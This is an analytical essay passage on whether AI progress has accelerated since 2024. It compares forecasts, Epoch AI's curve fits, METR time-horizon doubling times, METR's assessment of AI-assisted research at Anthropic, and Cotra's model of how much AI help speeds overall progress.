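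Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she did not account for companies also training their models for longer.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68 percent a year, but she lowered it because researchers might make slower progress on broad abilities than on one narrow, well-defined test. Later research suggested the opposite. Algorithms improve fastest on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, and matching the 2012 model had become easy. Cotra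 had written that she had spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other.

This looks like a rate gap, since the paper measured the wrong kind of task from the start. But Crox's figures are five-year averages, so they can't show whether algorithmic progress also sped up after 2020.

The threshold was so distant that this difference in growth rates moves the date by about ten years. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance in the model, takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model gave a median date of 2043, which moved to 2030 when Crox put in the new growth rates. Both versions assume steady growth in the inputs, and Davidson's also allows for AI speeding up its own development. Correcting the growth rates therefore brings the forecast forward by 13 years without adding any acceleration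 to the model.

### Forecasts that expected too much

People who expect AI to speed up have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress on this measure had been about 50 percent faster than its historical rate but had not included the large jumps he had thought possible.

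Naam found much larger overestimates when he compared forecasts with the work AI does inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's measure were 41 and 33 times higher, and the forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times higher.

Part of the gap with AI 2027 is a difference in level that comes from changing the measure. AI 2027 used METR-style task lengths and warned that real work might differ a lot from benchmark tasks. The rest comes from the slow growth in task lengths at OpenAI since June, which roughly tripled the gap, according to Faisal.

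Greenblatt's next forecast was instead too low. According to Zvi, he expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR later estimated a factor of about 2 in its study of Anthropic.

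## Measuring acceleration without the forecasts

Most of these AI forecasts leave it unclear whether the forecaster assumed too low a rate of progress or progress sped up later. Anyone who has data on progress over time can instead compare the rate in different periods. In April 2026, Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI capability.

Two of them were the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, with the time horizon in logarithms. Epoch AI built the third from several maths benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It then fitted eight curves to each measure:

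| Curve | Rate of progress |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant rate for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a pace that depends on the exponent |
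| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises ever faster and becomes infinite on a particular date |

More flexible curves nearly always fit known data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early results, measured how far it missed the later ones, then added one more result to the early data and repeated the process. For the Capabilities Index, the first fit used results up to June 2024. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance. Epoch AI also dropped results, singly or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would then score best.

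The choice of models can also affect the result. If companies release models more often, the extra data points alone can make progress look faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

On three measures, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because companies didn't train their models for WeirdML's restrictive conditions, but a change of pace would also have been hard to detect with only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

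The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and maths. Computers can check the answers, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

The reasoning split was also chosen with hindsight, since by April 2026 reasoning models were already known to have done well. Testing predictions on withheld data guards against overfitting a curve, but not against choosing the curve because of what happened. Results from after April are a better test because they could not have influenced that choice.

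### One change of pace or many?

Progress can speed up once, by jumping and then continuing at a faster constant rate. Epoch AI updated the analysis of its index with data from September 2026 and found that the record had risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 before. The line for reasoning models started in September 2024, almost 5 points above the old line, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate.

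The record rose at nearly the same rate in both halves of the reasoning period, though it should have risen faster in the second half if progress had kept accelerating. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. None of the models listed up to mid-August scored higher than Fable 5.

These two rates are less precise than they look. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5's score extends about 3 points either way, so the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. The index shows no further acceleration, but this uncertainty could hide a moderate amount.

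In the April study, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split. This is easy to reproduce. If a measure gains 6 points a year for two years and then 14 points a year for two years, the best-fitting quadratic, whose annual rate rises by 3.75 points each year, stays within 1.5 points of the measure throughout.

| Time after the data end | Quadratic minus broken line |
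| --- | --- |
| 6 months | 3 points |
| 1 year | 6 points |
| 3 years | 28 points |

Six months ahead, a curve whose pace changed once and a curve whose pace keeps rising differ by about as much as the uncertainty in one model's score. A test at that lead time can therefore show that the old straight line failed without showing which curve is right.

### METR's doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and estimated its doubling time at about seven months. The table compares this with later estimates, including Kinniment and colleagues'.

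| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.7 |
| 2024–2025 | 3.9 months | 3.1 |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 3.4 |
| November 2026 report, with new tasks | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

The only large change in doubling time is between the first row and the second. The later estimates differ by about 10 percent at most, and ErnestScribbler found that handling the human times differently can change the doubling time by almost that much. So the doubling times, like the Capabilities Index, suggest that progress sped up once, around 2024.

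The two measures are closely related, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the index goes with one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. Companies could raise that share quickly while it was small, but not indefinitely. The November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

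Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this range by early 2025, so its nearly constant difficulty can't explain the fast growth since then.

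### Few tasks at the top

Time horizons are least certain for the best models, which matter most for detecting recent acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) raised the possibility that an apparent acceleration was a statistical artefact, given intervals as wide as 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

A few lucky successes on the longest tasks in METR's old suite can greatly raise the estimated time horizon of a model near the top of the suite's range. Recent models succeed 50 percent of the time on tasks four to ten times as long as those they complete 80 percent of the time. If only the five longest tasks determined the time horizon, solving three of them instead of two would raise it by a factor of about two to four on a logistic curve with that slope. METR's estimates use all the tasks, so the real effect is smaller but still large.

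Looking only at record-breaking models makes this worse, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score is too high by chance. If measurement errors grow as models approach the top of the suite, records become increasingly inflated, and steady progress can look like acceleration. Epoch AI's check with numbered releases avoids most of this selection. The fast doubling time on METR's new, harder tasks suggests that the speed-up did not come only from the old suite's ceiling.

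### Benchmarks that follow the models

Besides arguing that AI capability has no interval scale, Lewis raises a problem that adding more tasks would not solve. People design benchmarks around current models, and companies then train new models with those benchmarks in mind. How fast a capability index rises may partly reflect this cycle.

Suppose researchers always write tests on which the best model scores 5 percent, and companies take a year to reach 90 percent. On a logistic curve, that is a gain of about 5.1 units, so an index that links one such test to the next will rise by about 5.1 units a year. If companies start training specifically for each test and reach 90 percent in six months, the index will rise twice as fast, even if models improve no faster at anything else.

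Epoch AI's two indices that sped up and the company index that METR used at Anthropic all combine benchmark scores. They could all show the same artefact, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The straight line on WeirdML is consistent with this objection, since companies had not focused on tests of that kind. METR's measure is less exposed because its units are human working time, but METR still has to write harder tasks when models master the old ones.

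This cycle could also hide acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that capability indices may tend to form straight lines because benchmark designers react so closely to models. If so, the steady gain of 14 points a year since 2024 is weaker evidence that the pace has stopped rising.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

Private data provide the main evidence that progress has sped up again since 2024. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to the company's benchmark scores, training data and staff. Anthropic's index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

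Zvi quotes METR's less precise overall judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. This claim covers only well-specified tasks. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index may overstate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

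METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI use accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

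Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these figures. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended this in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a plausible reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's team had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

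The public evidence allows a less dramatic reading, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), pointed out that the speed-up of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

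In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises METR's argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it lasted. Yet OpenAI's faster pace has also lasted. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-breaking models on Epoch AI's trend line since September 2024, and that line began when AI agents could contribute little to research. A lasting speed-up therefore doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, although METR may have stronger evidence that it could not publish.

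dprkay redrew METR's public chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. If one allows ten weeks for the new model to affect research, the later pace becomes 1.69 times as fast. METR's evidence is hard to square with a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in pace remains possible. dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

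### Temporary causes

Mythos Preview had already prompted a debate about acceleration in the spring. On Anthropic's index, it seemed to represent about six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

1. The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
2. Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model.
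3. AI was learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own errors.
4. AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd thought the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company that suddenly trains a much larger model gets some of its future progress early, but it can't keep increasing the size that quickly. Progress should therefore jump once and then return to its old rate.

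METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this explanation for the whole year. However, dprkay notes that METR may only have ruled out computing power as the cause of the faster trend, in which case a single jump would still be possible.

The third explanation would accelerate progress on METR's measure in particular. If the skills needed for a task that takes several weeks are also enough for one that takes several months, time horizons could suddenly grow very fast. A reader objected that junior software developers who can complete multi-week tasks don't automatically become as good as senior developers at planning a project that takes years.

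Todd also named signs to watch for over the following three months. One was whether Mythos Preview would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80 percent success. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version. Another was whether the next major models would beat the trend on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5 scored half a point above the trend, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about 2 points below it, all within the range expected from the trend. These two signs gave little support to the idea of a new acceleration.

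Revenue was another sign of acceleration, and Todd's favourite because it is hard to game. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But growth in the total can speed up even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. The total grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share. Todd thought something like this was happening as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, so growth might slow once Anthropic could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

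### Evidence from real work

Naam objects that all these trends may describe benchmarks better than they describe work, because the task lengths he found inside OpenAI and Google were much shorter.

A large gap in level is not by itself evidence for or against acceleration. The 33-fold gap at OpenAI is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. If performance on real work always lagged benchmark performance by 18 months, it would still improve at the same rate, and any acceleration would appear after the same delay.

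The same reply applies to one criticism in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, that the benchmark uses unrealistic tasks. METR's original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other agents, and had few resource limits or penalties for mistakes. These differences distort the trend only if AI is improving faster on neat tasks than on messy ones. That could well be the case, since companies train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

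Naam argues that the gap is growing, mainly because AI's task length at OpenAI rose slowly from June to October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more mixed picture. The first two rows of the table show its estimates of how often agents completed research tasks on their own. The other two come from a rough calculation that fits a logistic curve to those percentages, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

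| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50 percent success doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but at 80 percent it barely changes. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. The 80 percent figures are extrapolated far beyond the tasks in the table, but the October figure is close to Naam's adjusted estimate of 16 minutes. Naam's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the success rate he chose, though 80 percent is a reasonable concern for a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

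Workplace data also have a selection problem. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the average success rate will understate the improvement. Seven months of data can't show whether the pace at OpenAI has changed from earlier years.

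### What a known cause adds

Curves that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts, so deciding whether acceleration will continue requires some idea of its cause. Each curve corresponds to an assumption about how the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. If the rate is constant, progress follows a straight line. If the rate is proportional to the progress already made, the curve is exponential, and if it is proportional to the square of that progress, the curve is hyperbolic.

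A new training method that raises the rate of progress once would produce a broken line. AI that speeds up AI research could produce one of the accelerating curves, because better models would help researchers build the next models sooner. Whether it does depends on how much the models help and how quickly research gets harder.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help researchers would need to double the overall pace of AI progress. Researchers improve algorithms, but AI progress also comes from adding computing power, which they do not directly speed up. Algorithms would therefore have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making researchers u times as fast speeds up algorithmic progress by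 a factor of only the square root of u.

If s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, the overall pace is (1 − s) + s√u times the old pace. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to an s between two-thirds and one-half.

| Speed-up of researchers (u) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 to 2.3 |
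| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks that AI now has to make researchers perhaps 10 times faster to keep progress at twice the old rate. If AI's help stayed at that level, progress would gradually slow again. Acceleration would continue only if AI's help grew faster than the remaining ideas got harder.

Estimates of how much AI helps vary widely. Anthropic staff estimated a multiplier of about 2 with Opus 4.6 in February and 4 with Mythos Preview. By October their estimate was 12, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Todd cites Greenblatt's much lower estimate of 1.6 for Mythos Preview.

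OpenAI's researchers gave a similarly modest answer when asked how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. Their median answer was 40 percent. If 60 percent of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In Cotra's model, that would raise the overall pace by less than 20 percent. These answers are also only opinions, from a different company, but people may think harder when deciding what to give up than when guessing a multiple.

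AI assistance is unlikely to have started the acceleration. Anthropic's pace picked up around October 2025, but even the staff's estimate for February 2026 implies an overall speed-up of only 1.2 to 1.3 times. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If those causes persisted while AI's help kept growing, the pace should have risen during 2026. dprkay's guess of 1.5 and then 2 fits this account, but the data are still too noisy to rule out a faster but constant pace.

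Comparing companies can also test the cause. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI by November than in July, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Agents may help less than METR thinks, or they may be making each experiment more useful while computing power limits the number of experiments. In the second case, further gains in AI's help would add less than Cotra's model implies, because computing power is a bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the investigation.

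Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress will stop accelerating unless those inputs keep growing faster and faster or AI's help makes up the difference.

These explanations lead to different predictions. Epoch AI's straight-line trend projects a score of about 170 for a record-breaking model at the end of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 166 to 176. A much higher score would be evidence against a single speed-up in 2024. For Anthropic, if the staff's figure of 12 is right and doubles to 24 over the next year, Cotra's model implies a pace of about 3 to 3.6 times the old one, minus whatever is lost because ideas get harder to find. If the pace stays near twice the old one, either AI's help has stopped growing or something else is holding research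 back.
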